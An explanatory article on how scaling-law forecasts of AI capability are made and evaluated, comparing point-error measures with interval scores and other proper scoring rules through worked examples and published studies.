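# Interval scores and point errors for judging scaling-law forecasts of AI capability

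## How are scaling-law forecasts made, and how are they usually judged?

A scaling law is an empirical formula that relates a machine-learning model's performance to its size, the amount of training data and the amount of computation used to train it. Researchers fit the formula to models they have already trained, then use it to predict the performance of larger or later models. AI developers use these predictions to plan expensive training runs from cheap ones, and people who work on AI safety use them to anticipate capabilities before any system has them.

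Some fitted curves forecast much better than others, so their users need a way to rank them. Most published comparisons rank them by point error, the distance between a single predicted value and the value later observed. The interval score instead evaluates a predicted range, with penalties for the width of the range and for any outcome outside it.

### From compute to capability

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). For the transformer networks behind current language models, it is roughly 6 × N × T, where N is the number of parameters (the network's adjustable numbers) and T is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) that the network processes during training.

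Loss measures how badly a model predicts text that was not in its training data. At each position in a test text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. A model that assigns equal probability to every token in a 32,000-token vocabulary has a loss of ln 32,000, or about 10.4, which training then lowers.

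Loss tends to fall smoothly as compute grows, but it means little to people deciding what a system can be trusted to do. They look instead at benchmark scores, such as the share of a fixed set of exam questions that a model answers correctly. Forecasters therefore commonly fit one curve from compute to loss and another from loss to score. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) does this for 17 tasks. For each task, it fits a curve from compute to the loss on the correct answers, then an S-shaped curve from that loss to accuracy. It averages the 17 results and rescales them to a composite score called CORE. For a model left out of the fits and trained with about 1.2 × 10²¹ FLOP, it predicted a CORE score of 0.3837, and the actual score was 0.3865.

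An error in a loss forecast can grow when the loss is converted into a score. Suppose the score is 1/(1 + e^(k(L − m))), where L is the loss. At the curve's midpoint, L = m, a small error in the loss causes an error k/4 times as large in the score. With k = 10, a loss forecast that is off by 0.02 gives a score that is off by about five percentage points.

In *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025) fitted benchmark scores directly to compute, without the intermediate step of predicting the loss. They fitted on runs of up to 6 × 10²¹ FLOP and predicted larger ones. Their direct curve had a mean relative error of 2.0 percent over the benchmarks, while two versions of the two-step method had 6.4 and 6.7 percent. They attributed the gap to compounding errors. That probably explains only part of it, because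 on average the two-step curves also fitted the runs used for fitting less closely than the direct curves did.

### The main curve forms

The simplest widely used form is a power law with a floor:

L(C) = E + A · C^(−a)

Here C is compute, and E is the floor, the loss that remains at any amount of compute because text is never fully predictable. Fitting the curve gives the constants A and a. With an exponent a of 0.05, ten times the compute removes about 11 percent of the loss above the floor. Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, trace this form back to work on neural networks from 1994.

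The Chinchilla form, which a DeepMind team published in 2022 along with a language model of that name, splits the resources in two:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

N is again the number of parameters, and D is the number of training tokens. One term shrinks as the model grows and the other shrinks as the data grow, so a developer can use the fitted curve to divide a compute budget between model size and training data. In this formula a larger model is always better, which is wrong when data are scarce and a large model starts to memorise them.

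A plain power law is a straight line on a plot with logarithmic axes (once the floor has been subtracted), and real curves sometimes bend. Caballero and colleagues proposed the broken power law, which joins several straight segments smoothly. With one break it reads

y = E + B · x^(−c₀) · [1 + (x/d)^(1/f)]^(−c₁ · f)

where x is the resource and y the measure of performance. The break sits at x = d, f sets how gradual it is, and the slope on logarithmic axes changes from −c₀ to −(c₀ + c₁). Each further break adds one more factor in square brackets, and with it three more constants to fit. With no breaks the formula is the power law with a floor.

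Benchmark scores need a form with a ceiling as well as a floor. The usual choice is a sigmoid in the logarithm of compute:

S(C) = S₀ + (S_max − S₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^k)

In a sigmoid fit, the score starts at S₀ (often the score from guessing), reaches the halfway point at compute C_mid and levels off at S_max. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) fits a sigmoid to pass rates and leaves out the earliest, low-compute part of training because the fit is more stable without it. Krajewski and colleagues get a similar S shape with fewer constants by rescaling the score to Q, which is 0 at chance and 1 for a perfect score, and fitting −log Q = A/C^a.

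### How far out, and which models to hold back

Extrapolation distance is how far the target lies beyond the data used in the fit. For compute, it is the base-10 logarithm of the ratio between the target's compute and the largest compute in the fit. For forecasts by date, it is a number of months. Published tests vary widely in distance. Krajewski and colleagues tested models with up to 6.7 times the compute of the largest fitted model, a distance of 0.8 powers of ten. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) extrapolates to about 18 times, or 1.3 powers of ten. *Predict before you train* (2026), a study of models for particle physics, extrapolates to 113 times, or 2.1 powers of ten, with a mean relative error in the loss of 0.26 percent over five models. Caballero and colleagues include a case beyond 100,000 times.

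Researchers test a scaling curve without waiting for new models by fitting it to some existing models and checking its predictions for the rest. If they choose the withheld models at random, almost all of them fall between models used in the fit, so the test measures interpolation. Forecasting requires extrapolating beyond the fitted models, so the corresponding test withholds the largest or latest models.

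*Scaling Laws For Data-Constrained Dense Retrieval* (2026), which studies models that search document collections, uses intermediate designs. It withholds one model size at a time, then one data budget at a time, and finally all combinations of large models and large data budgets.

Held-out points are often used to choose a curve as well as to test it. *Scaling Laws for Robust Comparison of Open Foundation Language-Vision Models and Datasets* (2025) fits candidate curves below a compute threshold and prefers the one with the lowest error above it. This is a sensible way to choose, but the chosen curve's error on those points is then an optimistic estimate of its error on new ones. Caballero and colleagues describe a way to avoid this problem by choosing the number of breaks in the curve based on the error on the last few points of the fitting range, and keeping the points beyond that range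 for the final test.

### What a forecast can state

A point forecast is a single number, such as a score of 0.60. A prediction interval is a range that should contain the future outcome with a stated probability, written 1 − α, so a 90 percent interval has α = 0.1. Coverage is the share of outcomes that fall inside their intervals. If 14 of 20 outcomes fall inside intervals labelled 90 percent, coverage is 70 percent, and either the intervals were too narrow or the forecaster was unlucky.

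Intervals can be too narrow because of misspecification, which means that no setting of the curve's constants matches the true relationship. More data of the same kind do not fix this. Caballero and colleagues describe a small network learning four-digit addition, whose error begins to fall much faster once the training set passes about 415 examples. Even in a noiseless simulation, they could extrapolate the curve only when the fit included points from 415 examples upward. A power law fitted only to points below that break can match all of them and still be the wrong curve.

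### Four measures of point error

Let y be the observed value, ŷ the predicted value and n the number of targets. The usual summaries are these:

- Mean absolute error (MAE) is the average of |y − ŷ|.
- Root mean squared error (RMSE) is the square root of the average of (y − ŷ)².
- Mean relative error is the average of |y − ŷ| / y, usually given in percent.
- Root mean squared logarithmic error (RMSLE) is the square root of the average of (ln y − ln ŷ)².

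In *Scaling Laws Under the Microscope*, Ivgi, Carmon and Berant (2022) proposed using mean relative error to measure how well a curve predicts results for larger models, separately from how well it fits the small ones. Caballero and colleagues used root mean squared log error (RMSLE) in their comparison, and *Unified Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) still uses it to report extrapolation results.

Take three withheld models with error rates of 0.40, 0.20 and 0.05 on some benchmark, and two made-up curves that predict them.

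| | Observed | Curve A | Curve B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.47 |
| Model 2 | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.19 |
| Model 3 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| MAE | | 0.030 | 0.027 |
| RMSE | | 0.031 | 0.041 |
| Mean relative error | | 26.7% | 7.5% |
| RMSLE | | 0.283 | 0.098 |

Curve A misses by 0.04, 0.02 and 0.03, and Curve B by 0.07, 0.01 and 0. B has the lower MAE, but A has the lower RMSE because squaring gives more weight to B's one large miss. B does much better on the relative and logarithmic measures, because A's miss of 0.03 on Model 3 is 60 percent of the observed value. An RMSLE of 0.098 means a typical miss by a factor of e^0.098, or about 10 percent. For small errors, RMSLE and relative error are nearly equal.

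Real comparisons show the same disagreements between absolute and relative error. Krajewski and colleagues' study tests two versions of the two-step method, one connecting loss to score with a straight line and the other with an S-shaped curve. The straight line has the lower MAE (0.044 against 0.047), but the S-shaped curve has the lower mean relative error. Their direct power law had its largest MAE, 0.056, on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Its largest relative error was on LBPP, a programming test with scores so low that a miss of 0.015 amounted to 13 percent.

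In *Scaling Laws For Data-Constrained Dense Retrieval*, whether extrapolation to the large corner was harder than the test that withholds data budgets depends on the error measure. Extrapolation has about half the RMSE (0.021 against 0.041) but a higher mean relative error (4.45 percent against 2.77 percent).

Averages can also hide where a curve fails. *Skaling* (2026) tests several curve forms on 112 withheld high-compute runs. The Chinchilla form's average relative error is about 2.3 percent over all of them, but 3.5 percent in the band developers care about most, where model size and data are in the best proportion.

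### Which single number each measure favours

The choice of measure also determines what a forecaster should report. Suppose a forecaster believes that a benchmark score has a 70 percent chance of continuing along its present curve to 0.40, and a 30 percent chance of breaking upward to 0.80. The median is 0.40 and the mean is 0.52. Reporting the mean gives a lower expected squared error than reporting the median (0.034 versus 0.048), but a higher expected absolute error (0.168 versus 0.12).

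In general, the expected squared error of a forecast m is lowest at the mean, because it changes with m at the rate 2(m − mean), which is zero only there. The expected absolute error changes at the rate P(y < m) − P(y > m), so it is lowest at the median, where half the probability lies on each side. Expected squared logarithmic error is lowest at the geometric mean, which is 0.49 in the example. Expected relative error is lowest at a median that gives extra weight to small outcomes, so it favours low forecasts.

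When a forecaster's belief is symmetric, the mean and median are the same, so the choice of error measure matters little. Beliefs about capability far beyond the data are often lopsided, because a break in the trend may or may not come, and the measure then has to match the question. RMSE favors the mean, so anyone who asks forecasters for a median and ranks the answers by RMSE will rank honest answers below those shaded toward the mean. The mean can also be far from any score the forecaster expects, as it is for the forecaster who reports 0.52.

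### A comparison on nine datasets

Bryant and Liu (2026), in *Practical Scaling Laws*, compared six curve forms under several holdout designs, which makes their study a good test of how far a ranking by point error depends on the design. Four of the forms come from earlier work on single curves or on grids of model size and data: the Chinchilla form, the broken power law with two breaks, a form called M4 that runs in an S shape between the floor and the loss of an untrained model, and Farseer, a nine-constant form whose exponents change with model size. A fifth, by Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues, extends the Chinchilla form to training that repeats its data, with each repetition counting for less. The sixth is Bryant and Liu's own:

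L = E + (L₀ − E) · h/(1 + h), with h = p/N^a + q/T^b + r · N^c/D^d

L₀ is the loss of a model that has learned nothing, T is the number of training examples including repeats, and D is the number of distinct examples. The terms of h account for the model being too small, too little training, and overfitting (memorising scarce data). The loss cannot exceed L₀, but with a fixed amount of data it can increase as the model grows.

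One study trained four sets of models, on handwritten digits (MNIST), small photographs (CIFAR-100), simulated fluid flow (Darcy) and simple children's stories (TinyStories), and also used five published grids of language-model runs. Its high-compute holdout was roughly the tenth of the runs with the most compute, and its high-data holdout was the runs with the most distinct data. The study refitted each scaling-law formula to 200 random resamples of the remaining runs and reported the median root mean squared error in the logarithm of the loss, which is the same as the RMSLE.

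Their own form had the lowest error in 16 of the 18 combinations of dataset and holdout, and in those 16 the best rival's error was typically 1.5 times as large. On the grid of runs behind the original Chinchilla paper, its error at high compute was 0.008, or under one percent, compared with 0.023 for the Chinchilla form. On the four sets of runs they trained themselves, where data repeat many times, its high-compute errors ranged from 0.083 to 0.183.

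One of the two defeats came on TinyStories at high compute. There the ranking changes with the test:

| Curve form, on TinyStories | In-sample | Random cross-validation | High-compute holdout | High-data holdout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bryant and Liu | 0.076 | 0.076 | 0.183 | 0.056 |
| Muennighoff | 0.085 | 0.084 | 0.079 | 0.063 |
| Chinchilla | 0.137 | 0.138 | 0.167 | 0.063 |
| Broken power law | 0.196 | 0.197 | 0.336 | 0.221 |
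| M4 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.331 | 0.222 |
| Farseer | 0.261 | 0.258 | 0.127 | 0.062 |

In-sample error is the error on the runs used in the fit. Cross-validation splits the runs at random into five parts and predicts each part from the other four. The forms rank in the same order on both tests, with Bryant and Liu's first and Farseer last. At high compute, Farseer moves up to second and Bryant and Liu's form drops to fourth. The drop does not depend on one fit, since Muennighoff's form beat Bryant and Liu's in 94 percent of the resamples.

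The reverse happens on the Chinchilla grid, where Bryant and Liu's form ranks fourth in cross-validation, with an average error of 0.028 compared with 0.014 for Muennighoff's, but first at high compute.

A good in-sample fit is also weak evidence because, as Bryant and Liu note, a form with more free constants almost automatically fits its own training data better. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) found a similar split between in-sample fit and accuracy on withheld runs when it varied which small training runs it used and kept the curve forms fixed. The set of runs with the lower in-sample RMSE (0.17 against 0.20) had the higher RMSE on withheld runs (about 0.24 against 0.16), and the other set did better in 97 percent of 1,500 paired comparisons.

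The winning form's lead warrants some caution because Bryant and Liu designed that form, and their method put the broken power law at a disadvantage. They fitted the broken power law, like M4, to one quantity at a time, although the grids vary both model size and data. In Caballero and colleagues' comparison, where only one resource varies at a time, the broken power law had the lowest RMSLE on 69 percent of image-classification tasks and 75 percent of language tasks. Some holdouts are also very small. One published grid has only 35 runs, and each test withheld four of them.

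Bryant and Liu's results all concern loss, so they test the step from compute to loss but not the step from loss to capability. The extrapolations are also short. Even the test that Bryant and Liu call far extrapolation has only seven targets, at 1.7 to 5.4 times the fitted compute (0.2 to 0.7 powers of ten). A ranking at that range is weak evidence about forecasts that extrapolate by two or three powers of ten.

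### What a point error leaves out

Suppose two extrapolation models both forecast a benchmark score of 0.60, and the new system scores 0.45. The first model's 90 percent interval runs from 0.40 to 0.80, and the second's runs from 0.58 to 0.62. The two forecasts have the same MAE, RMSE, mean relative error and RMSLE. But only the wide interval includes the actual score, and a developer who had planned around the narrow one would have been badly misled.

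A small point error can also come from luck. Ivgi and colleagues fitted power laws to small language models on nine tasks and predicted the performance of a larger model. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, performance did not improve steadily with size, and the fit was the poorest of the nine. Yet the forecast was off by less than one percent (0.708 against 0.715). The fit was much better on RACE, a reading test, but the forecast missed by 9 percent, so someone judging by point error alone would trust the BoolQ curve more.

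Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) note in *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* that most existing methods give only point estimates, and they describe a case where a point estimate is clearly not enough. A flat stretch of a curve is consistent with both performance having levelled off for good and a steep improvement that has yet to begin. An interval can cover both outcomes, but a point forecast has to pick one or fall somewhere between them.

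Krajewski and colleagues list the lack of calibrated prediction intervals among the limitations of their study. Because their functional form lost two tests, Bryant and Liu added a method for putting a prediction interval around the forecast of any fitted curve.

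## What does an interval score reward and punish?

The interval score turns one prediction interval and one outcome into a single number, and lower is better. Let l and u be the lower and upper ends of a 1 − α interval, and let y be the outcome. Then

IS = (u − l) + (2/α) · max(0, l − y) + (2/α) · max(0, y − u)

The first term is the width of the interval. The other two are penalties for an outcome below l or above u, and at most one can be above zero. For a 90 percent interval α is 0.1, so a miss raises the score by 20 times its distance from the nearer end. The multiplier is 4 for a 50 percent interval and 100 for a 98 percent interval.

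Suppose a 90 percent interval for a benchmark score runs from 0.50 to 0.70.

| Outcome | Width | Penalty | Interval score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.66 (covered) | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 |
| 0.71 (narrowly missed) | 0.20 | 20 × 0.01 = 0.20 | 0.40 |
| 0.85 (badly missed) | 0.20 | 20 × 0.15 = 3.00 | 3.20 |

An outcome one percentage point outside the interval adds as much to the penalty as the interval's whole width. The score doesn't depend on where an outcome falls inside the interval, so 0.51 and 0.60 get the same score.

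The two forecasts of 0.60 had the same point error when the system scored 0.45, but their interval scores differ. The interval from 0.40 to 0.80 scores 0.40, while the one from 0.58 to 0.62 scores 0.04 + 20 × 0.13 = 2.64. If the system had scored 0.60, the narrow interval would have had the better (lower) score, 0.04 against 0.40. The narrow interval scores better whenever the outcome falls inside it or less than 0.018 outside it.

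The rule is often called the Winkler score, after a 1972 paper by Robert Winkler. In *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, Gneiting and Raftery (2005) trace it to Winkler and to a 1968 paper by Dunsmore. Their paper, published in a journal in 2007, is the usual reference for the formula and for the proof that honest forecasting gives the best expected score. They write the score with a minus sign, so higher is better.

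### Two pinball losses

Each end of the interval is a forecast of a quantile. The τ-quantile is the value that the outcome falls below with probability τ. A central 90 percent interval runs from the 5 percent quantile to the 95 percent quantile, which leaves a 5 percent chance on each side. The pinball loss scores a forecast q of the τ-quantile:

- τ · (y − q) if the outcome is above q
- (1 − τ) · (q − y) if the outcome is at or below q

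For the 95 percent quantile, the loss is 0.95 per unit of distance when the outcome is above the forecast and 0.05 when it is below, a ratio of 19 to 1. Allen, Burnello and Ziegel (2025), in *Assessing the conditional calibration of interval forecasts*, write the interval score as 2/α times the sum of two such losses, one for the lower endpoint l with τ = α/2 and one for the upper endpoint u with τ = 1 − α/2.

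We can check the identity by cases. If the interval covers y, the losses at l and u are (α/2)(y − l) and (α/2)(u − y). They add up to (α/2)(u − l), and multiplying by 2/α gives the width. If y is above u, the losses are (α/2)(y − l) and (1 − α/2)(y − u), which add up to (α/2)(u − l) + (y − u). Multiplying by 2/α gives the width plus the penalty, (2/α)(y − u). The calculation is the same if y is below l.

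A scoring rule is proper if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe. As q rises, the expected pinball loss changes at the rate P(y ≤ q) − τ. This rate is negative below the τ-quantile and positive above it, so the expected loss is lowest at the τ-quantile. The interval score is proper because it is a multiple of the sum of two pinball losses, one for each end of the interval, so its expected value is lowest when both ends are the forecaster's true quantiles.

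The same result follows from weighing width against expected penalty. Suppose a forecaster believes there is an 8 percent chance that the outcome will exceed u. Raising u by 0.01 adds 0.01 to the width but reduces the expected penalty by about 20 × 0.08 × 0.01 = 0.016, so the forecaster should raise it. If the chance is 3 percent, raising u reduces the expected penalty by only 0.006, so the forecaster should lower it instead. The two effects are equal when the chance is 5 percent.

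The interval with the best expected score depends on only two quantiles of the forecaster's beliefs, so it can leave out a rare jump in capability. In the earlier example, the trend had a 30 percent chance of breaking upward to 0.80 instead of leading to 0.40. A 90 percent interval from 0.40 to 0.80 scores 0.40 either way, while one that contains only 0.40 has an expected score of 0.3 × 20 × 0.40 = 2.4. If the chance of a break is 4 percent, an interval that leaves out 0.80 has an expected score of 0.32, which is better than 0.40, so an honest 90 percent interval leaves the jump out. A 98 percent interval includes it, because the expected score without it would be 0.04 × 100 × 0.40 = 1.6.

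### Point forecasts as intervals of zero width

A point forecast m is an interval of zero width, with l = u = m. Its interval score is (2/α) · |y − m|, which at the 90 percent level is 20 times the absolute error. Ranking point forecasts by average interval score therefore gives the same order as ranking them by mean absolute error (MAE).

The interval score also reduces to a point error as the stated probability, 1 − α, approaches zero. The central interval narrows to the median and 2/α approaches 2, so the score approaches twice the absolute error of the median. Brehmer and Gneiting (2020) note in *Scoring Interval Forecasts* that the median can count as a 0 percent central interval.

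In a contest scored at the 90 percent level, a forecaster who submits a single number is treated as completely certain and penalized at the full rate for every miss. A forecaster whose intervals contain every outcome is ranked only on their width, no matter how far their centres are from the outcomes.

### What a wrong spread costs

Suppose the outcome has a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. A forecaster gets μ right but states a standard deviation of kσ. The forecaster's 90 percent interval is then μ ± aσ, where a = 1.645k, and its width is 2aσ.

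Let φ be the standard normal density and Φ(a) the probability that a standard normal variable falls below a. The average distance by which outcomes exceed the upper end, counting the others as zero, is σ · [φ(a) − a(1 − Φ(a))]. The lower end contributes the same amount. Multiplying both by 20 and adding the width gives

expected score = σ · {2a + 40 · [φ(a) − a(1 − Φ(a))]}

| Stated spread | Coverage | Width | Expected penalty | Expected score |
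|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25σ | 32% | 0.82σ | 9.06σ | 9.9σ |
| 0.5σ | 59% | 1.64σ | 4.62σ | 6.3σ |
| σ | 90% | 3.29σ | 0.84σ | 4.1σ |
| 2σ | 99.9% | 6.58σ | 0.01σ | 6.6σ |
| 4σ | over 99.99% | 13.16σ | 0 | 13.2σ |

The honest forecast has the lowest score, and most of that score comes from its width. Stating half the true spread raises the score by about 52 percent and stating twice the true spread raises it by about 60 percent, so the rule does not generally favor cautious forecasters. As the stated spread shrinks to zero, the score rises to a limit of about 16σ, which is the score of a correctly centered point forecast. The score has no limit as the interval widens, and beyond about 4.9 times the right width it is worse than that of the point forecast.

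The curve is flat near the right spread. A forecaster who states a spread of 0.8σ or 1.25σ scores less than 7 percent worse than one who states σ, and a test with only a few targets is unlikely to detect the difference.

A wrong centre also worsens the score. If the spread is right but the centre is off by σ, the expected score is about 6.4σ, slightly worse than if the spread were halved. Allen and colleagues got similar results when they simulated 1,000 outcomes with σ = 1. Intervals from the true distribution scored 4.23 on average, and intervals with the centre off by one scored 6.55.

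### Why coverage alone can be gamed

A forecaster who knows nothing can still pass a coverage check, the most natural test of a set of intervals. Suppose the forecaster states an interval from 0 to 1, which cannot miss, for nine of ten benchmarks, and an interval containing only zero for the tenth. If the tenth outcome is 0.60, coverage is exactly 90 percent and the average interval score is (9 × 1 + 20 × 0.60)/10 = 2.1. Intervals of width 0.20 that miss one time in ten, by 0.02, also have 90 percent coverage, but their average score is 0.24, where lower is better.

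Requiring narrow intervals as well as correct coverage does not solve the problem. Gneiting and Raftery tested this on a simulated series in which the next value is normally distributed, with a spread that changes at every step. They compared three ways of making 95 percent intervals, with 100,000 forecasts each. The scores below have the sign changed so that lower is better.

| Method | Coverage | Average width | Interval score |
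|---|---|---|---|
| True quantiles at each step | 95.01% | 4.00 | 9.55 |
| One fixed interval from the long-run distribution | 95.08% | 5.45 | 16.09 |
| Narrowest intervals with 95% coverage on average | 94.98% | 3.79 | 10.64 |

The narrowest intervals save width by shrinking to a point on the hardest steps, where the spread is largest and the forecast should be least confident. The width saved is small compared with the penalties for the resulting misses.

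A score with a fixed penalty for each miss would encourage this behaviour. Suppose a forecaster predicts when a system will pass some threshold, and the score is the interval's width plus 10 months for any miss. If the forecaster's belief is normal with a standard deviation of one month, the best interval to report has about 90 percent coverage. With a standard deviation of two months, the best interval has 76 percent coverage. With four months it has zero width, because any widening adds more to the score than it saves in expected penalties. Casella, Hwang and Robert (1993) warned in *A Paradox in Decision-Theoretic Interval Estimation* that losses combining size and coverage linearly can give paradoxical results. The interval score avoids this problem because its penalty grows with the distance of the miss. Doubling the forecaster's uncertainty doubles both the width needed for a given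 coverage and the typical size of a miss, so the best interval keeps its 90 percent coverage.

Real forecasts with similar coverage can also differ in quality. Allen and colleagues scored eight methods for predicting how many comments a Facebook post would receive, using 8,190 test cases. One neural network had 90 percent coverage and an average interval width of 1.11, and scored 6.17. Another had 89 percent coverage and a wider average interval of 1.57, but got a better score of 4.34 because its misses were smaller.

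*Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* (Bracher, Ray and colleagues, 2020) compares two influenza forecasting models whose intervals were about equally wide. The 80 percent intervals of the first model contained 88 percent of the outcomes, and those of the second contained all of them. The first model's coverage was closer to 80 percent, so it was better calibrated by that measure. The second still had the lower, and therefore better, interval score because it incurred no penalties for outcomes outside its intervals.

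### Which intervals can be scored at all

Many intervals have a 90 percent chance of containing the outcome. The central interval leaves 5 percent of the probability on each side, while the shortest interval covers 90 percent in the smallest possible range. The two are the same for a symmetric belief with a single peak, but they differ for a lopsided one.

Brehmer and Gneiting asked which kinds of interval have a scoring rule that gives the best expected score only to the correct answer. They found that the central interval has many such rules, while the shortest interval has none for several broad classes of beliefs, including all single-peaked distributions over counts with a given peak. They leave open whether one exists for some smoother classes, such as mixtures of normal distributions. There is also no such rule when forecasters are asked only for any interval with a 90 percent chance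 of containing the outcome.

One of their examples shows why the shortest interval fails. Under belief A, 90 percent of the probability lies evenly between 0 and 1, and under belief B it lies evenly between 0 and 2. In both, the remaining 10 percent lies between 2 and 5. The shortest 90 percent interval is [0, 1] for A and [0, 2] for B. It is also [0, 2] for any mixture of the two beliefs, because even a small share of B leaves less than 90 percent between 0 and 1.

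Suppose a suitable scoring rule existed. It would give [0, 1] the better expected score under A and [0, 2] the better expected score under B. The difference between the two intervals' expected scores changes linearly as the mixture moves from A to B, so it is zero at some mixture. At that mixture, the wrong answer [0, 1] would score as well as the right answer [0, 2], which contradicts the assumption.

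Two extrapolation models that forecast the same distribution can get different interval scores if they build their intervals differently. Suppose the wait until a new system appears has an exponential distribution with a mean of 10 months, and both models forecast this distribution. The shortest 90 percent interval runs from 0 to 23.0 months, and the central one runs from 0.5 to 30.0 months. Their expected interval scores are 43.0 and 39.7, so the model that reports the shortest interval scores 8 percent worse.

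Brehmer and Gneiting also considered intervals of a fixed length, which the forecaster positions to make a hit as likely as possible. Essentially the only scoring rule that works for such intervals is counting hits. The share of forecasts that land within five points of the outcome is therefore a legitimate score, but it rewards forecasters for finding the most likely ten-point range and does not measure the uncertainty around it.

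For the central interval, all the suitable rules are essentially sums of two pinball-type losses. They may measure distance after applying an increasing function, such as the logarithm, to the ends and the outcome. The Winkler form becomes the only choice, apart from rescaling and terms that do not depend on the forecast, under two conditions. It must penalise misses above and below alike, and it must also meet one of these requirements:

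- Adding the same constant to the interval and the outcome leaves the score unchanged.
- Multiplying the interval and the outcome by a positive constant multiplies the score by that constant, and the score changes smoothly with the ends of the interval.

An asymmetric interval score can penalise surprises on one side more heavily. Allen and colleagues describe a version for an interval from the α₁-quantile to the α₂-quantile, which multiplies the distance of a miss below the interval by 1/α₁ and the distance of a miss above it by 1/(1 − α₂). An interval from the 8 percent quantile to the 98 percent quantile still has 90 percent coverage, but the penalty is 50 times the distance for an outcome above it and 12.5 times the distance for an outcome below it.

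When a benchmark has few questions, the central interval may not be unique. In one of Brehmer and Gneiting's examples, a count takes the values 0, 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities 0.1, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.1. Four different intervals qualify as the central 80 percent interval, from [1, 2] with 80 percent coverage to [0, 3] with 100 percent. All four have an expected score of 3, so the interval score treats them as equally good, whereas a coverage test would count [0, 3] as too cautious.

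Because the interval score has the units of the outcome, average scores are comparable only when they cover the same targets. Skill scores remove the units by dividing a forecaster's improvement over a reference forecast by the largest possible improvement, but Gneiting and Raftery warn that such scores are generally improper, even when the underlying score is proper.

### Scoring more than one interval

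A single 90 percent interval leaves out everything between its ends. To use more of the forecast, epidemiologists ask for a median and several intervals and combine them in the weighted interval score. With K intervals and a median m, it is

WIS = [ |y − m| + α₁ · IS₁ + … + α_K · IS_K ] / (2K + 1)

Here IS₁ is the interval score at level 1 − α₁, and so on. The weights cancel the 2/α in each interval score, so the result is twice the average pinball loss over the 2K + 1 quantiles. With no intervals, it equals the absolute error.

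Suppose a forecast has a median of 0.60, a 50 percent interval from 0.55 to 0.65 and a 90 percent interval from 0.48 to 0.72. If the outcome is 0.75, the absolute error is 0.15 and the interval scores are 0.50 for the 50 percent interval and 0.84 for the 90 percent interval. The weighted score is (0.15 + 0.5 × 0.50 + 0.1 × 0.84)/5, or about 0.097. The COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which collected predictions from many research groups, asked for a median and 11 intervals, with levels from 10 to 98 percent.

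With more and more evenly spaced levels, the weighted interval score approaches the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which judges a whole predictive distribution. Let F(x) be the forecast probability that the outcome is at most x. The CRPS is the integral over all x of [F(x) − 1{x ≥ y}]², where 1{x ≥ y} is 1 if x is at least y and 0 otherwise. It is also equal to

E|X − y| − ½ · E|X − X′|

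where X and X′ are independent draws from the forecast. For a point forecast the second term is zero and the CRPS is the absolute error, as Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, note. MAE is thus a special case of all three scores.

The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability density that the forecast assigned to the outcome, and higher is better. Computing it requires a full distribution rather than an interval alone. The score depends only on the density at the outcome, so probability placed close by does not raise the score. If that density is zero, the score is minus infinity. Bracher and colleagues describe an influenza contest that cut the log score off at −10 to avoid this, which made the score improper.

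If the outcome is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, a forecaster who states a normal distribution with the correct centre and a standard deviation of kσ has an expected CRPS of σ · [√(2(1 + k²)/π) − k/√π]. With σ = 1, the expected log score is −0.92 − ln k − 1/(2k²).

| Stated spread (σ = 1) | Interval score, 90% | CRPS | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 9.9 | 0.68 | −7.5 |
| 0.5 | 6.3 | 0.61 | −2.2 |
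| 1 | 4.1 | 0.56 | −1.4 |
| 2 | 6.6 | 0.66 | −1.7 |
| 4 | 13.2 | 1.03 | −2.3 |

All three scores are best at the honest spread, but they rank the other forecasts differently. The interval score and the CRPS are better at a spread of 0.25 than at a spread of 4, while the log score is much better at 4. Under a normal forecast, the log score worsens with the square of the distance measured in stated spreads, so an ordinary outcome gives an overconfident forecaster a very poor score. The interval score worsens only in proportion to distance.

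More data would not remove this disagreement, because the table shows expected values. Waghmare and Ziegel point out that proper rules can rank imperfect forecasters differently even with unlimited data, so the rule has to suit the application. The choice of rule matters for extrapolations far beyond the fitted data, which are almost certainly imperfect.

Bracher and colleagues give an example in which the log score and the weighted interval score rank two forecasts differently. The forecasts are of a count, such as hospital beds needed. Their means are 60 and 80, and the one with the lower mean is more spread out. The outcome is 190. The lower forecast gets a slightly better log score (−9.37 against −9.69) because its wider spread gives 190 a little more probability. The higher forecast gets a better weighted interval score because its quantiles are mostly closer to 190. A hospital that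 prepared for the 95 percent quantile would have had 128 beds under the higher forecast and 118 under the lower one, so the forecast with the better weighted interval score was more useful for planning.

### Separating miscalibration from lack of information

A high interval score can mean that the intervals were dishonest or careless, or that the forecaster knew little. Allen and colleagues separate these causes by writing the expected score as

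uncertainty − discrimination + miscalibration

Uncertainty is the score of the best single interval used for every case. Discrimination is how much the forecasts improve on that score once their systematic errors are corrected. Miscalibration is how much worse the actual intervals score than the corrected ones.

In the simulation, each outcome is normal with σ = 1 around a centre that itself varies between cases with a standard deviation of 1. A forecaster who knows nothing about the centres can do no better than one fixed interval, which has an expected score of 5.83. A forecaster who knows each centre and states the right spread gets 4.13, so discrimination lowers the score by about 1.71. A third forecaster knows each centre but states half the true spread, which adds 2.14. The expected score is then 5.83 − 1.71 + 2.14, or about 6.3, which is worse than knowing nothing about the centres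 and using the best fixed interval.

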